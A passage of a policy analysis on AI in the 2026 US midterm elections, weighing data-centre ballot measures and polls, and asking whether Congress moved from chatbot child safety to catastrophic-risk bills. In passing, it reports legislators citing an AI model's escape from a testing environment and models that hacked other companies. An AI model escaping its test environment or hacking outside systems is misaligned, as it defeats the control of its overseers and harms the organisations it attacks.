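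### Data centres on the ballot

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Children's use of chatbots does not seem to have been the main theme, judging by the Tech Oversight Project's count of Democratic advertisements.

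Analysts disagreed about how much AI affected the election. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI played a role but did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's cautious reading deserves some weight because Hashim edits Transformer, which covers AI safety and has an incentive to find that AI decided the election.

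The best evidence for a larger effect is an NBC exit poll, cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In Jain's poll that spring, only 6 percent had named AI as one of their top two issues. Much had happened between the two polls, but the questions also differed, and a voter worried only about electricity bills could have called "AI and data centers" a major factor. The exit poll also does not show that the issue changed which party anyone voted for.

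If any AI issue crowded out the others during the campaign, it was data centres. Gage reports that communities voted against the data-centre industry on 40 of 41 local measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) counted data centres among the biggest losers of the midterms, perhaps ahead of the Republicans. Californians had no comparable vote on protecting children because OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted their ballot measure, and there was no ballot measure on extinction risk.

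Trahan (2026), a legislator with a bill to pass, argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Polls show wide support for guardrails, but a vote for a Democrat because of inflation was not an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act.

### Did the same legislators change their minds?

This period can be read in at least three ways: child safety replaced catastrophic risk as the meaning of AI safety in Congress, the two coexisted, or child safety took over for a while until the July incident and the September warnings reversed the shift. The best way to choose between these readings is to look at the careers of legislators who worked on both subjects, because a count of bills cannot show whether anyone gave up one subject for the other.

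Hawley and Blumenthal pursued both issues at once. They introduced their AI evaluation bill in September 2025, the same month in which Hawley chaired the hearing with the parents, and the GUARD Act followed in October. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that child safety replaced catastrophic risk, since the two senators most associated with chatbots and children were proposing federal tests of advanced AI at the height of the publicity about Adam Raine. It also counts against the third interpretation, because they were interested in frontier models before the July incident. The incident gave them a better argument for a bill they had introduced a year earlier.

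There is also little sign that concern about child safety led the two senators to take up catastrophic risk, since they began work on a broad AI framework before the hearing. They seem to have started from a general distrust of AI companies and applied it to both subjects.

Cruz's position changed more. In 2025 he tried to stop states from regulating AI and offered an exception for children to win Blackburn's vote. In 2026 he put child safety first in July, then helped draft a duty of care for catastrophic risks in September. On the surface, this fits Tegmark's prediction that rules for children would lead to rules against catastrophe. Cruz and Klobuchar had also sponsored the Take It Down Act together, and that earlier law, which protects children among others, may have made it easier for them to cooperate.

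But the Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, which Cruz had long wanted, and he may have had to offer more to get it. Exceptions for children had not been enough in 2025, and after Mythos and the July incident, a federal law that ignored catastrophic risk would have been hard to defend.

Other sponsors' reasons also count against the idea that child safety led Congress to frontier bills. Trahan cited Mythos's hacking ability, Houchin the escape from a testing environment, and Jacobs the models that hacked other companies. Doug Fiefia had presented a teenager's death as the reason for a frontier bill in Utah, but none of these sponsors did so.

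Both campaigns argued that someone outside the companies should check their work. Maloy wanted developers to "show they've done their homework" and "an outside set of eyes" to look it over. Common Sense Media had also used the homework comparison when it campaigned for audits of chatbots. Anyone could think of the comparison independently, so it is weak evidence of influence, but legislators who have heard it about chatbots will find it familiar.

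Coexistence is therefore the best description, although events in 2026 greatly increased attention to catastrophic risk. Attention to children did not fall as a result, and in November senators were still working on bills about online harm to minors.

The new Congress will be a harder test of whether child safety displaces catastrophic risk, because sponsors of both kinds of bill will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the committees and decide which subject to take up first. According to Solender, Lieu had privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. That committee could consider chatbots and frontier models together, or supporters of the two kinds of bill could compete over its agenda too.
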